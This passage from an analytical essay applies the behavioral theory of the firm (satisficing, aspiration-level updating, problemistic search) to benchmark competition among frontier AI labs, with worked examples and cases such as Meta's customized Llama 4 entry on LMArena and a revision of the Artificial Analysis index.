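# The behavioral theory of the firm applied to research competition among AI developers

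## Two accounts of how an AI developer decides

The behavioral theory of the firm describes how organizations make decisions. Herbert Simon, Richard Cyert and James March developed it at the Carnegie Institute of Technology during the 1950s and early 1960s as an alternative to the textbook economic model, in which a firm picks whatever course of action yields the most profit. In their account, an organization compares its results with a target, looks for a remedy if they fall short, and otherwise mostly carries on as before. Management scholars have since tested these ideas on many kinds of company. None appears to have tested the theory directly on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, so applying it to them means inferring from other settings.

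Suppose a frontier developer's newest model scores ten points below a rival's on a prominent benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that is used to compare models. The developer has enough computing power for one large training effort before its next release. It can refine its current method, which will probably add a few points, or commit much of its computing power to an untried method, which might put it ahead of the rival or yield nothing.

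### What an optimizer would have to know

In the classical model of choice, as Simon (1978) describes it in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the decision maker must know every alternative and know or be able to compute the consequences of each. The decision maker must also be certain how it values those consequences, now and later, and be able to compare them on one consistent measure, however different in kind they are. The model also covers uncertain results if the lab can assign probabilities to them. The lab then multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products for each method, and picks the method with the highest sum.

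An untried method has no track record from which a lab could estimate the probabilities of different results. The value of a given score also depends on what rivals release in the meantime, so the lab has to guess what they will do while they make the same guess about the lab. Simon thought that game theory, the mathematics of such mutual guessing, had mainly shown that there is no unambiguous criterion of rational choice for these situations.

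Few economists suppose that managers do these calculations. Milton Friedman defended the theory by arguing that unrealistic assumptions do no harm if the predictions are good enough for the purpose. Simon answered in the lecture that other theories often make the same successful predictions. Gary Becker, for example, had shown that under many decision rules, including irrational ones, people buy less of a good when its price rises, because the higher price limits what they can afford. When researchers observed choices directly, as in Howard Kunreuther's work on who buys flood insurance, people did not even behave as if they had done the calculation. These studies covered individuals, not organizations, so the finding applies to a lab's leadership only by analogy.

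### What a satisficer would do

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed a much less demanding procedure. The chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines the alternatives in turn, and takes the first satisfactory one. Simon called this satisficing. The lowest result that counts as satisfactory on a given goal is the aspiration level, a term from psychology. Simon's example was a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and sells to the first buyer who offers more.

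Searching for a good enough option can take far less computation than searching for the best one. Simon estimated that sixteen chess moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. In each of the two positions he tried, a player looking only for a clearly winning line had to examine fewer than 100 variations.

Some choosers with a fixed standard would search forever, so in Simon's model the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A failed search can also lead the chooser to consider alternatives it had ignored. Simon expected more persistent choosers to rely more on widening the search and less on lowering the standard. This difference matters for a lab that trails its rivals, which may accept second place or consider approaches it had ignored.

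A satisficing lab would ask whether its score is good enough compared with its previous model's or the rival's, rather than rank its two methods. If the score fell short, the lab would consider remedies one at a time, probably starting with more data or a longer training run, and adopt the first that promised to close the gap. It would evaluate the untried method only if these more familiar remedies failed, whereas an optimizing lab would consider that method from the start.

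The developer may also try to avoid the choice by finding another option. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They disliked that option and tried to invent alternatives that depended less on the uncertain event. This was casual evidence (Simon called it "crude empiricism"), but a lab could respond similarly by running a small trial of the new method before making any large commitment.

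### The firm in Cyert and March

Simon's 1955 model described a single decision-maker. Cyert and March extended the approach to companies in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. They treated the firm as a coalition of managers, employees, investors and others who want different things. The members arrive at several goals by bargaining, each expressed as an aspiration level, and the firm never fully reconciles them. It attends to different goals at different times and leaves each department to work on its own part. Cyert and March called this the quasi-resolution of conflict. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model*, a later study of the book's model of two competing firms, groups quasi-resolution with uncertainty avoidance, problem-driven search and organizational learning.

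Uncertainty avoidance means that firms would rather react to events than forecast them. They deal with problems as feedback arrives, and they use contracts and industry conventions to make their surroundings more predictable. If labs behave this way, they would probably respond to a rival's release after it happens rather than position themselves years ahead.

According to the course summary *Performance Feedback Theory*, a firm begins problemistic search when a result falls below its aspiration level, or target. It first looks for solutions close to the problem. If it finds none, it searches more widely and may also consider a lower target. The firm bases its targets on its own past performance, its peers' performance and its previous targets.

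Two observations in Simon's lecture help to explain why a benchmark score could become such a target, and why the search might start in one place rather than another. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, Simon studied two agencies that jointly ran the city's playgrounds. They agreed on the program's aims but quarreled constantly over money, because neither could measure what a dollar of maintenance or a dollar of play supervision contributed to those aims. Simon concluded that organizations in this position judge their decisions by subordinate goals that they can measure. "Build the most useful AI" is also an unmeasurable aim, and a benchmark score is a convenient substitute.

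The other observation comes from an exercise in which executives read the same business case. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives mostly saw a problem of internal organization. In a lab, the data, hardware and algorithms teams might each trace the ten-point gap to their own field. The prevailing diagnosis would then determine which remedy the lab examined first. That order can decide the outcome for a satisficer, which stops at the first adequate option.

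*Unfinished business* (2023), a meta-analysis of 205 studies, describes earlier findings on the theory in ordinary companies as inconsistent. Many studies find that firms search more when they fall below target, but some studies do not. Above target, some firms change less while others change more.

### Satisficing and optimal search

A lab that stops searching early may be optimizing rather than satisficing, because search takes time and money and even an optimizer stops at some point. In 1961, George Stigler analyzed this problem for the buyer of a used car, who keeps looking until the cost of another search equals its expected return. Simon had solved a similar problem in the appendix to the 1955 paper, in which a house seller receives offers day by day and must accept or refuse them before seeing the next ones. The lowest offer the seller should accept today equals the sale price they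 can expect if they refuse today and act optimally from tomorrow on. The seller computes it by working backward from the last day.

In an invented example of the same reasoning, a lab can test one new method a month for three months, cannot go back to a method it has passed over, and must adopt the third if it reaches it. Each method brings a gain equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 points, and each further month of testing sets the lab back by the equivalent of 1 point.

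- In month three the lab takes what comes, which is 5 points on average.
- In month two, moving on is worth 5 − 1 = 4 points, so the lab should accept any gain above 4.
- Six times in ten the month-two gain exceeds 4, and it then averages 7. Reaching month two is therefore worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8 points.
- In month one, moving on is worth 5.8 − 1 = 4.8 points, and this is the lab's first acceptance threshold.

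If the monthly cost doubles to 2 points, the same steps give a first threshold of 3.45. The optimal searcher also has a "good enough" value, but calculates it from the costs and the odds. Simon pointed out that this calculation requires virtually complete information about the distribution of future offers. A seller without that information starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers that come in.

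A satisficing lab in the same position instead bases its threshold on its past gains or its rival's lead. It may insist on 7 points because its last upgrade brought 7, or on 10 because the rival is 10 points ahead. Doubling the testing cost does not change the threshold until disappointing searches gradually lower it, whereas a new release by the rival can change it immediately.

The optimal searcher may also respond to a rival's release, but only if the release changes the odds or value of a gain. It often does in a patent race, a model in which firms choose research effort to maximize expected profit and the first to succeed takes the prize. A reaction to a rival is therefore weak evidence for either account. A lab's standard would be more informative if it stayed the same after a clear change in costs, or changed when only the rival's score had changed.

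Simon conceded that, in long-run equilibrium, choice with adapting aspiration levels might be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs included. This equivalence requires a fairly stable environment, which frontier AI research has not been.

### The regress objection

An optimizer ought to account for the resources that thinking uses, but this raises an old difficulty. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. Under standard theory, the person must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that a theory that allowed for the cost of computation would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

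The trouble arises because deciding how much to think is itself a decision. Our lab could run small experiments to estimate the odds of the untried method. It would then have to decide how many to run, and before that how much staff time to spend planning them, and so on without end. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, put the problem formally. At the first level, the agent finds the rule that picks the best action in every circumstance. Using a rule takes resources, so at the second level the agent looks for the rule whose benefit most exceeds the value of the resources it uses. The agent may then choose a different rule, or even a different action, and the second-level calculation also takes resources.

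Mongin did not think this refuted optimizing in general. Every decision principle faces a regress, including satisficing, since one can always ask whether satisficing is a satisfactory way to decide. Some regresses are harmless because the recommendation stays the same from some level upward, so the agent can stop there. The objection has force when the recommendation keeps changing from level to level. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* reviews attempts to escape the regress by weakening the norms of rational choice or by judging behavior by the deliberation that led to it.

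The regress is less of a problem for satisficing as a description of what organizations do. A lab can adopt last year's gain as this year's target out of habit, without concluding that it is the best target or even considering the question. This ends the regress, but nothing guarantees that the target is sensible.

Defenders of optimization reply that bounded rationality, Simon's general term for decision making within limits of knowledge and computing ability, is a minor adjustment to the theory of optimal search. They argue that it amounts to satisficing, which is simply search that takes into account how much computation it requires. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, reports this argument as put by the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, who stated it in order to reject it.

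Both premises are doubtful. Bounded rationality also covers the use of measurable subgoals and the division of decisions among specialists, as in the Milwaukee case. And, as Simon argued, including information costs gives a decision maker more to compute, because they must also weigh the costs and benefits of better estimates. Satisficing makes the problem smaller. Defenders of optimization can still claim that firms act as if they had solved the larger problem, but only evidence about behavior can settle that.

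### When maximizing on current beliefs does worse

Satisficing may be more than a second-best procedure for those who cannot optimize. A simulation gives some reason to doubt that maximizing on one's current beliefs is always the better course, even in the short run. Fang and Levinthal (2009), in *Near-Term Liability of Exploitation*, studied problems in which a payoff comes only after a long series of steps. Their simulated organizations made ten yes-or-no choices, giving 1,024 possible combinations, and changed at most one choice at a time. Only two combinations had a payoff, one much larger than the other. Over repeated runs, the organizations gradually learned which intermediate steps led toward a payoff.

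After this learning phase, Fang and Levinthal compared two ways of using the same beliefs. Maximizers almost always took the step they believed was best. The others followed a softmax rule, which makes steps with a higher believed value more likely. The probability of each step is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is its believed value and τ sets how often the organization departs from the step it believes is best. After 50 learning runs, maximizers reached the better payoff 73% of the time and softmax organizations 82%. After 150 runs the difference had fallen to 1%, and from 250 runs onward the maximizers did better.

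Experimenting kept its advantage even when Fang and Levinthal switched off learning in the final run, so the advantage did not come only from new information. Early beliefs were patchy and led many organizations toward the nearer, poorer payoff. Those that strayed from their beliefs sometimes reached regions where the signs of the better payoff were stronger. But with τ above about 30, the softmax rule came close to random choice and always did worse than maximizing.

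The result weakens the assumption that a lab must be making a mistake when it doesn't choose the option it currently rates best. It does not vindicate Simon's satisficing, because softmax has no aspiration level or stopping rule. Training a frontier model resembles the simulated problem in one respect, since labs make choices about data and design long before they see a final score. It is unknown whether labs' beliefs about untried methods are more like those after 50 runs or after 250, and the answer probably varies by method.

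### Three meanings of a riskier bet

Whether a lab that falls behind takes riskier bets depends on what "riskier" means. People use the word in at least three senses, and a lab's bets can become riskier in one sense without becoming riskier in the others.

Outcome risk is the spread of possible results of a research bet. Suppose that refining the current method will bring between 2 and 4 points, with all results in that range equally likely, while the untried method has a one-in-five chance of bringing 15 points and otherwise brings nothing. Both average 3 points, but the untried method has far more outcome risk. Only the untried method can close a ten-point gap, so a lab focused on its rival's score might prefer it.

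The stake is the share of its resources that a developer commits to one bet. If one lab gives the untried method 5% of its computing power and another gives it 60%, the odds of success are the same, but failure does the first lab little harm and may leave the second without its next release.

Safety risk is the chance that a choice causes harm to the developer or to others. A lab that cuts its testing for dangerous capabilities from eight weeks to two to release sooner raises this risk, even if the model comes from a familiar method and its score is predictable. A speculative research idea that stays on a few machines in the laboratory may have high outcome risk but little safety risk.

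The behavioral theory applies most directly to outcome risk and stake, because it describes how far from current practice a firm searches and what resources it commits to what it finds. Applying it to safety risk requires a further assumption about how the lab treats safety, for example as a goal with its own aspiration level that competes with the benchmark score for the lab's attention.

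## Aspiration levels and what counts as falling behind

A lab's performance gap is its actual performance minus its aspiration level, and a negative gap is a shortfall. A lab that scores 50 on a benchmark where its rival scores 60 therefore has a shortfall only if its aspiration level is above 50. Two labs with the same score may behave quite differently if their aspiration levels differ.

### The Cyert-March updating rule

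Cyert and March combined the influences of old targets, own results and peers' results in one formula:

A(t) = a1 × A(t−1) + a2 × P(t−1) + a3 × C(t−1)

A is the target, P is the organization's own performance, and C is the performance of comparable organizations. The weights a1, a2 and a3 sum to one. The historical aspiration, which comes from the organization's own past results, is weighted by a2, and the social aspiration, which comes from the results of others, is weighted by a3. When a1 is large, the target changes slowly.

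In an invented example, two labs' scores stay at 50 and 60, and the lower-scoring lab sets each new target by giving a weight of 0.5 to its previous target, 0.2 to its own score and 0.3 to its rival's score. If its first target is 52, its next is 0.5 × 52 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 = 54. The target rises even though the lab missed the old one, because the rival's score is higher. Later targets are 55 and 55.5, approaching 56, so the lab's shortfall grows from 2 points toward 6 and it stays dissatisfied.

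The leader starts with a target of 58. Its next target is 0.5 × 58 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 56, and later targets approach 54. The leader's score goes from 2 points above its target to 6 above, so the lab becomes more satisfied even though neither lab's model has changed.

In the long run, the gap equals the difference between the two scores multiplied by a3/(a2 + a3), which here gives 10 × 0.6 = 6 points. The weight on the old target affects only how fast the gap reaches that value. A lab that gave its rivals no weight would eventually be satisfied with whatever score it had, while a lab that gave its own results no weight would end up the full ten points below its target.

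AI scores rarely stay constant, and this changes the result. If both labs gain g points every period, a target based on last period's scores lags, which improves each lab's long-run gap by g/(a2 + a3), or 2g with these weights. When both labs gain 3 points a period, the laggard's shortfall of 6 disappears, so it is exactly on target although still ten points behind its rival. With gains of 4 points, it would be 2 points above target. Rapid field-wide progress could therefore keep a trailing lab satisfied, provided that it bases its targets only on past results. A lab that expects steady gains would probably add them to its target, and the shortfall would return.

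### Which version fits firm data

Researchers rarely observe firms' targets directly, so they have to assume a formula for them. *A comparison of alternative measures of organizational aspirations* (Bromiley and Harris, 2014) tested three. The weighted-average version combines a firm's own past results and its industry's results into one target, as Cyert and March did. The separate version uses them as two targets, one historical and one social, that influence behavior independently. In the switching version, a firm below the industry average aims for that average, while a firm above it aims for 1.05 times its own last result.

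Applied to the two labs with constant scores, the versions give different pictures:

| Version | Laggard, scoring 50 | Leader, scoring 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (Cyert-March rule, long run) | Target 56, so 6 short | Target 54, so 6 above |
| Separate | Level with its own past, 10 below its rival | Level with its own past, 10 above its rival |
| Switching | Target 60, so 10 short | Target 63, so 3 short |

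The main objection to blending is that it makes a firm that consistently beats its industry aim for less than it has already achieved, as the leader's column shows. Bromiley and Harris considered this unlikely. Under the switching version, the leader is satisfied only if it keeps improving by 5% a period.

Bromiley and Harris asked which version best explained three outcomes: misreported accounts, spending on research and development, and the spread of analysts' earnings forecasts, a measure of how uncertain a firm's income is. The spending and forecast data each covered more than a thousand firms between 1994 and 2007. For misreporting, they matched 435 firms that had restated their accounts with 435 similar firms that had not. They compared the versions on each outcome using three ways of handling extreme values and two statistical criteria, which gave 18 comparisons. The separate version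 fitted best in nine, the switching version in eight and the weighted average in one.

The switching and separate versions nearly tied partly because the two criteria favored different versions. The switching version, which has the fewest parameters, scored best in seven of nine comparisons on the criterion that penalizes extra parameters more heavily, while the separate version scored best in seven on the other. The separate version also did better in further tests, which added one version's predictions to another's. The weighted average had some explanatory power when used alone, so the worked example still fairly illustrates how targets adapt, though the leader's growing contentment is its least supported part.

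The success of the separate version matters for AI because a lab can easily beat its own previous model and lose ground to its rivals in the same month. Bromiley and Harris acknowledged that the theory does not specify what a firm does when it meets one standard and misses the other.

Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, measured targets directly by collecting the sales figures that executives at 388 US public companies had to reach to earn their bonuses between 2006 and 2016. The previous year's sales had a standardized weight of about 0.82 in the new target, and the previous target had a weight of about 0.05. The industry's median sales had a weight of 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

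This evidence that rivals hardly matter may not carry over to benchmark scores. Sales depend heavily on a company's size, so the median competitor's sales are a poor guide to how well a large company should do. Benchmark scores put all labs on one scale. When Luo and Shinkle used return on assets, a ratio that is easier to compare between large and small companies, the industry's results did have a significant effect. Rivals also had more influence on sales targets in industries with less predictable growth. Frontier AI is such an industry, which suggests that labs give rivals more weight than the average company does. For targets based on earnings per share, though, unpredictability had the opposite effect.

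The answer also depended on which rivals Luo and Shinkle used for comparison. Sales targets rose with the average sales of the top 5% or top 25% of firms, showed no significant relation to those of the top 20%, and fell with those of the top 10%. This pattern is hard to explain with any theory of aspirations. Companies probably differ in whom they compare themselves with, so no single definition of the reference group fits them all.

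### Absolute, average-based and rank-based targets

The updating rule describes how a target moves but not the terms in which a lab states it. A lab might aim for a score of 70, for a better score than the average frontier model, or for a place in the top three. On a given day all three targets could require the same score, but the required scores diverge as the field changes.

Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, analyzed the difference with a simple mathematical model. Many agents each hold one of a very large number of options, and every option has a payoff between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each period then runs as follows:

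1. Each agent compares its last result with its target.
2. An agent that met its target keeps its option. An agent that missed it switches to a random new option and takes whatever payoff comes.
3. At the end of the period, each option has a probability q of receiving a new random payoff. This probability is the model's turbulence.

All agents share the same fixed target. Denrell and colleagues looked for the target that gives the highest average performance in the long run, and found a different answer for each way of stating it. The best absolute target is 1/(1 + √q). The best average-based target is simply to match or beat the average, whatever the turbulence. The best rank-based target is to beat a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + √q) of the field. Some values of q show how the targets move:

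| Turbulence q | Best absolute target | Best average-based target | Best rank-based target | Resulting performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.83 | The average | Beat 17% of the field | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | The average | Beat 33% of the field | 0.67 |
| 0.64 | 0.56 | The average | Beat 44% of the field | 0.56 |

The absolute target falls as turbulence increases because a good option soon loses its value, which makes a long search for one less worthwhile. All three kinds of target lead to the same performance when set at their best levels, since each then corresponds to the same payoff.

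The rank-based target rises because of what Denrell and colleagues call a ratchet effect. Suppose there are 100 agents and only the worst must search. It searches until it overtakes another agent, then the new worst agent searches, and so on. The payoff needed to avoid last place gradually rises, while at any time the other 99 agents keep their current options. In a turbulent setting, one searcher is too few. If each agent's payoff has a 10% chance of being redrawn each period (q = 0.1), about ten payoffs are redrawn every period, and about five of them end up below 0.5, the average payoff of a random option. All five of those agents should search, so the target has to be higher.

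Setting a rank-based target too high greatly reduces performance. At a turbulence of 0.25, performance is 0.67 if everyone aims to beat a third of the field and 0.65 if everyone aims to beat half. If everyone aims to beat 90%, the formula gives about 0.54, barely above the 0.5 that agents would get by choosing at random. Nine in ten agents are then dissatisfied in every period, however good their options are, so they keep abandoning good options along with bad ones. An absolute target of 0.9 is also too high, but performance is better, at about 0.60, because any number of agents can meet an absolute target at once, and about 31% do in this case.

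Several features of the model limit what it implies for AI labs. Denrell and colleagues modeled people within a firm whose senior management wants the highest total performance. They note that the agents could also be firms, but nobody sets targets for competing labs with their joint performance in mind. The average may also be the wrong measure for a race, where the top result matters most. If four of five labs pick new options at random, the best of their picks still averages 0.8.

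Progress in the model does not accumulate either. Every search is a fresh draw, whereas a lab builds on what it learned from earlier AI systems and can keep selling the old one while it explores. Also, for some distributions in which a few options are worth vastly more than the rest, the best rank-based target falls as turbulence increases. A high target can do well there in a stable setting because a few great finds make up for many wasted searches. If AI breakthroughs are distributed like this, the case against very ambitious rank targets is weaker.

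### When only first place will do

A lab with a rank-based aspiration level could, at the extreme, treat only first place as satisfactory. If five labs do so, four of them fall short of their aspirations at any given time. Progress across the field does not reduce that number, because a new model satisfies its developer only by displacing another lab's model from first place. "Satisficing" may no longer be the right term for such labs.

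A lab that aims to lead its rivals still satisfices in a formal sense, because it stops searching at the first satisfactory result. If five labs share this aim, a leader that is one point ahead has met its target and has no reason, under this rule, to look for a ten-point lead. The other four labs keep searching because they have not met theirs, and from outside their constant search may look like an attempt to maximize.

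A lab that wants only first place can choose different projects from a lab that maximizes its expected score. Suppose that the laggard, at 50 against its rival's 60, can take either a certain gain of 8 points or an untried method's one-in-five chance of 15. The certain gain is better on average, 8 points against 3. But 58 is as unsatisfactory as 50 to a lab that wants only first place, so it would take the gamble. An optimizer would do the same if the whole prize went to the winner. An observer could therefore infer from the gamble that the lab wants first place, but not whether it satisfices or optimizes.

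In Simon's account, repeated failure lowers the aspiration level, which cannot happen if a lab's target is permanently first place. If a lab stays in fourth place for years and never revises that target, calling it a satisficer explains little, since nothing it can realistically achieve will end its search. The lab will probably revise its target, though. It may settle for the top three, or redefine first place as first in coding or first at a certain price, and the concept of satisficing is then useful again.

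Research on ordinary companies suggests that many judge themselves against similar firms rather than against the best performers. Blettner, Koliloglu and Lechler, in *Self-Assessment Versus Self-Improvement Motives*, combined 99 studies that had used different reference groups. The further companies fell below similar firms, the more they changed, with a correlation of −0.098 between performance and change. For falling below the best performers, the correlation was −0.001, although this rests on only seven estimates. Blettner and colleagues suggest that companies far behind the leaders may come to see them as too different to be relevant. That explanation fits a small firm in a large industry better than it fits the third of five frontier labs, for which the leader is also one of the few similar firms.

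Labs' announced ambitions are also an unreliable guide to their aspiration levels. Keum and Eggers (2018) argue that managers have an incentive to raise performance expectations because this helps them acquire resources. A lab that says it will be first may be speaking mainly to investors while planning internally for second or third place.

### Choosing a yardstick

Even a lab committed to first place has to choose what to be first in, such as a public index, revenue, or internal tests of unreleased models. Bromiley and Harris tested six measures of financial performance. Net income gave the best fit in 10 of 18 comparisons, ahead of more refined measures such as return on assets, even though it depends on a company's size and managers can manipulate it. Bromiley and Harris attribute this to the press, analysts and bonus schemes all focusing on reported income, so managers have to care about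 it even if they think it a poor measure.

A prominent index may influence AI labs in the same way. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reports that Google said in the second sentence of its Gemini 4 Carbon announcement that the model ranked first on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm. According to the firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 of the index combines nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted 25%. Artificial Analysis chose these weights, and a lab that is strongest in coding would rank higher if coding counted for half. The index also consists mainly of English text, so it gives little credit for work on speech, images or other languages.

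Bromiley and Harris point out that managers might place the same result above or below the reference level by changing the comparison. Blettner and colleagues describe earlier research on self-enhancement, in which decision-makers who feel threatened by poor results compare their organization with weaker ones. A trailing AI lab could compare its model only with others of a similar size or price, or only with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It could also compare its own unreleased model with its rivals' released ones, although the rivals may have better unreleased models that the lab cannot test.

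In the behavioral theory, a firm that measures itself against a lenient standard can count a shortfall as a success, and so not start the search that a stricter comparison would have prompted.

### Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and reported early results for a larger one, Behemoth. Whether Behemoth was ahead depended on which models it was compared with. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news item on the release, reports that Behemoth outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several benchmarks. Behemoth trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

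The dispute that followed concerned Maverick's rating on LMArena, a website that rates models by having visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta's announcement, as quoted by a reader in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, gave a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. That version reached second place, but Meta had released a different version to the public.

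LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and it announced policy changes. The customized model's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and contained more emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena tested the standard Maverick, it came 32nd. *Llama 4 Maverick*, by the research organization Epoch AI, ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

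Meta had some defense because LMArena had not specifically forbidden customized versions, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental", as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. Meta told reporters that it was experimenting with different versions.

The episode shows that a developer can reach a benchmark target without improving its general product. Tuning a model to voters' tastes may raise its rank more, and cost less, than improving its reasoning or accuracy. The episode does not show that Meta tuned the model because it had missed a target, since a company that simply wanted the best publicity at launch could have done the same. Managers who knew about the customized version would also have had little reason to judge Meta's real position by that version's rank, so Meta may have used a different measure internally.

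### A revised index and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had just introduced, ranked fourth on version 4 of the Artificial Analysis index. On October 27, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4 with version 5, which dropped the unchanged model to ninth.

Pearl offers two explanations. Private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, apparently to stop developers from preparing their models with published test material. If Kimi had benefited from such preparation, its old rank was too high. The physicist Stephen Hsu instead thought that US models were stronger in mathematics and science, which the Chinese labs he had spoken to had not prioritized. In that case, Moonshot did worse on the new index because of subjects in which it had never aimed to do well.

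If a lab's target was fifth place or better, the revision immediately moved it from meeting the target to missing it. The revision also disrupted the lab's comparison with its own past performance, because scores on the old index are a poor guide to scores on the new one. The lab would have to rescore its earlier models to tell whether it was improving. It could also judge itself by a different benchmark. Kimi had taken first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer use, and Moonshot could present that as the result that mattered.

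An optimizing lab would respond to the revision only if it learned something new about its model's weaknesses, or if it expected customers and investors to follow the new ranking. Such revisions are therefore a promising way to test the behavioral theory. A researcher could compare the later projects of labs that lost places with those of labs that did not, and check whether the change in rank still affected those projects after controlling for what the new tests revealed and for any loss of business.

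### Whether customers still care about the top score

If customers pay mainly for the best model, a lab will usually reach the same conclusion about whether it is behind by looking at its revenue as by looking at its rank. Data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers can use models from many companies, suggest that the two measures now agree less often. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of the tokens (the small pieces into which models divide text) processed on the platform in the week of November 23, up from 31% a year earlier.

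Price seems to be a large part of the reason. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, examined about six weeks of OpenRouter data from August and September. Roughly 80% of the volume went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% to models that cost $5 or more. Selland was testing the management scholar Clayton Christensen's argument that market leaders eventually offer more performance than mainstream customers will pay for.

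However, models with closed weights still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter. Token counts exaggerate the importance of cheap models because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, repeatedly send the same material back to a model. In October, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request that OpenRouter classified as human.

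Neither measure shows whether first place itself is worth much. Closed models include cheap ones as well as the highest scorers, so their share of spending doesn't measure what customers pay for the top rank. OpenRouter also acknowledges that it doesn't cover the whole market, and customers who buy directly from a lab may have different priorities.

Whether a lab is falling behind can depend on whether it measures itself by benchmark rank or by usage. In early December, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, about six times as many as the model in second place, while Claude Opus 5.5 came fourth. DeepSeek would have had good reason to be satisfied if its target were usage on OpenRouter, but if it aimed for first place on the Artificial Analysis index, it would still have had several competitors to overtake.

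## How a shortfall sets off a search for remedies

Once a lab's managers accept that a result is below target, they begin problemistic search, meaning they look for a way to fix the shortfall. Where they look first and how far they search determine whether the lab does anything unusual.

### From shortfall to remedy

Take the trailing lab of the earlier example, which scores 50 against a long-run target of 56. Its search might run as follows.

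1. Managers notice the shortfall. A lab that watches only its revenue may not notice for months that its model has slipped.
2. They settle on a diagnosis, for example that the model is weak at coding.
3. They try remedies close to the symptom and to what the lab already does. More coding data raises the score to 52, and a longer training run raises it to 55.
4. One point is still missing, so they widen the search to methods that the lab has never used.
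5. They adopt the first method that promises to close the gap. It brings 8 points, for a score of 63.
6. They stop. Another idea, which would have brought 15 points, stays untested.

With a target of 55, the lab would have stopped after the longer training run and never looked at the new method. The theory therefore predicts that labs that fall behind will bet on unfamiliar methods mainly when familiar remedies have proved insufficient. A lab with many small improvements still available could trail its rival for a long time without making such a bet.

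The sequence is also slower in practice than in theory. A large training run takes months, and a rival's next release may raise the target before the lab knows whether its first remedy worked. Managers who expect the familiar remedy to fail may then widen the search before they see its results.

### Motivated, simple-minded and biased

The first of Cyert and March's three claims about this kind of search is that it is motivated, meaning that a particular problem starts the search and solving that problem ends it. This fits AI labs imperfectly, because they pay researchers to look for new methods whether or not the last model did well. Ordinary companies do this too. In *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts and analyst coverage*, Gentry and Shen (2013) note that research budgets stay fairly stable from year to year because firms have made search a routine. So a shortfall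 at a lab is more likely to redirect research than to start it.

Cyert and March also called search simple-minded, meaning that managers start from a simple idea of cause and effect and give it up only when it fails. They assume that the cause lies near the symptom and the solution near current practice. If a model writes poor code, they look at the coding data first, although the real cause may be an old decision about how to divide chips among teams. When nearby remedies fail, Cyert and March expected firms to turn to the parts of the organization least able to defend their resources. In a lab, that could be a long-term research group with no product of its own, which might lose its computing power even though it did not contribute to the poor result.

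The third claim is that search is biased. People's training affects what they notice, as when sales and manufacturing executives found different problems in the same business case. Their hopes also affect their estimates. A lab choosing between remedies usually has to rely on forecasts from the teams that would carry them out, and those teams may want the work. Old conflicts also bias search, because a team that has asked for more chips all year can present the same request as the answer to the new problem.

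### Local and distant search in an AI lab

A firm can search for remedies close to its current practice (local search) or far from it (distant search). For a frontier lab, local remedies mostly involve using more of what it already uses, such as computing power or data. More distant remedies include adopting a new architecture (the basic design of the neural network) or training method, reorganizing to change who makes decisions, and acquiring another company for skills or technology the lab lacks.

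The same remedy can be more distant for one company than for another. An acquisition may be routine for a company that buys several firms a year, while a new architecture may disrupt it deeply. Copying a rival can be distant search because the method is new to the lab, yet carry only moderate outcome risk because the rival has already shown that the method can work.

A search's distance from a lab's current practice is separate from its stake, the resources the lab commits to it. A lab that spends 60% of its computing power on one run of its current recipe is searching locally with a large stake, while a lab that tries a new architecture on a few machines is searching far from its practice with a tiny one.

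The usual explanation is that firms search locally first because it takes fewer resources and involves less risk. This may be less true of AI labs, where scaling up a familiar method can cost far more than a small trial of an unfamiliar idea. If so, labs may run many small distant searches alongside their local ones, and the theory's sequence of local search before distant search would apply mainly to large commitments.

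### When people skip the local stage

The standard sequence also treats the firm as a single decision-maker. Banerjee, Lampel and Bhalla (2019), in *Two Cheers For Diversity*, objected that the people in a firm differ, and that some go straight to an unfamiliar approach. They tested this on 33 six-person teams at executive workshops.

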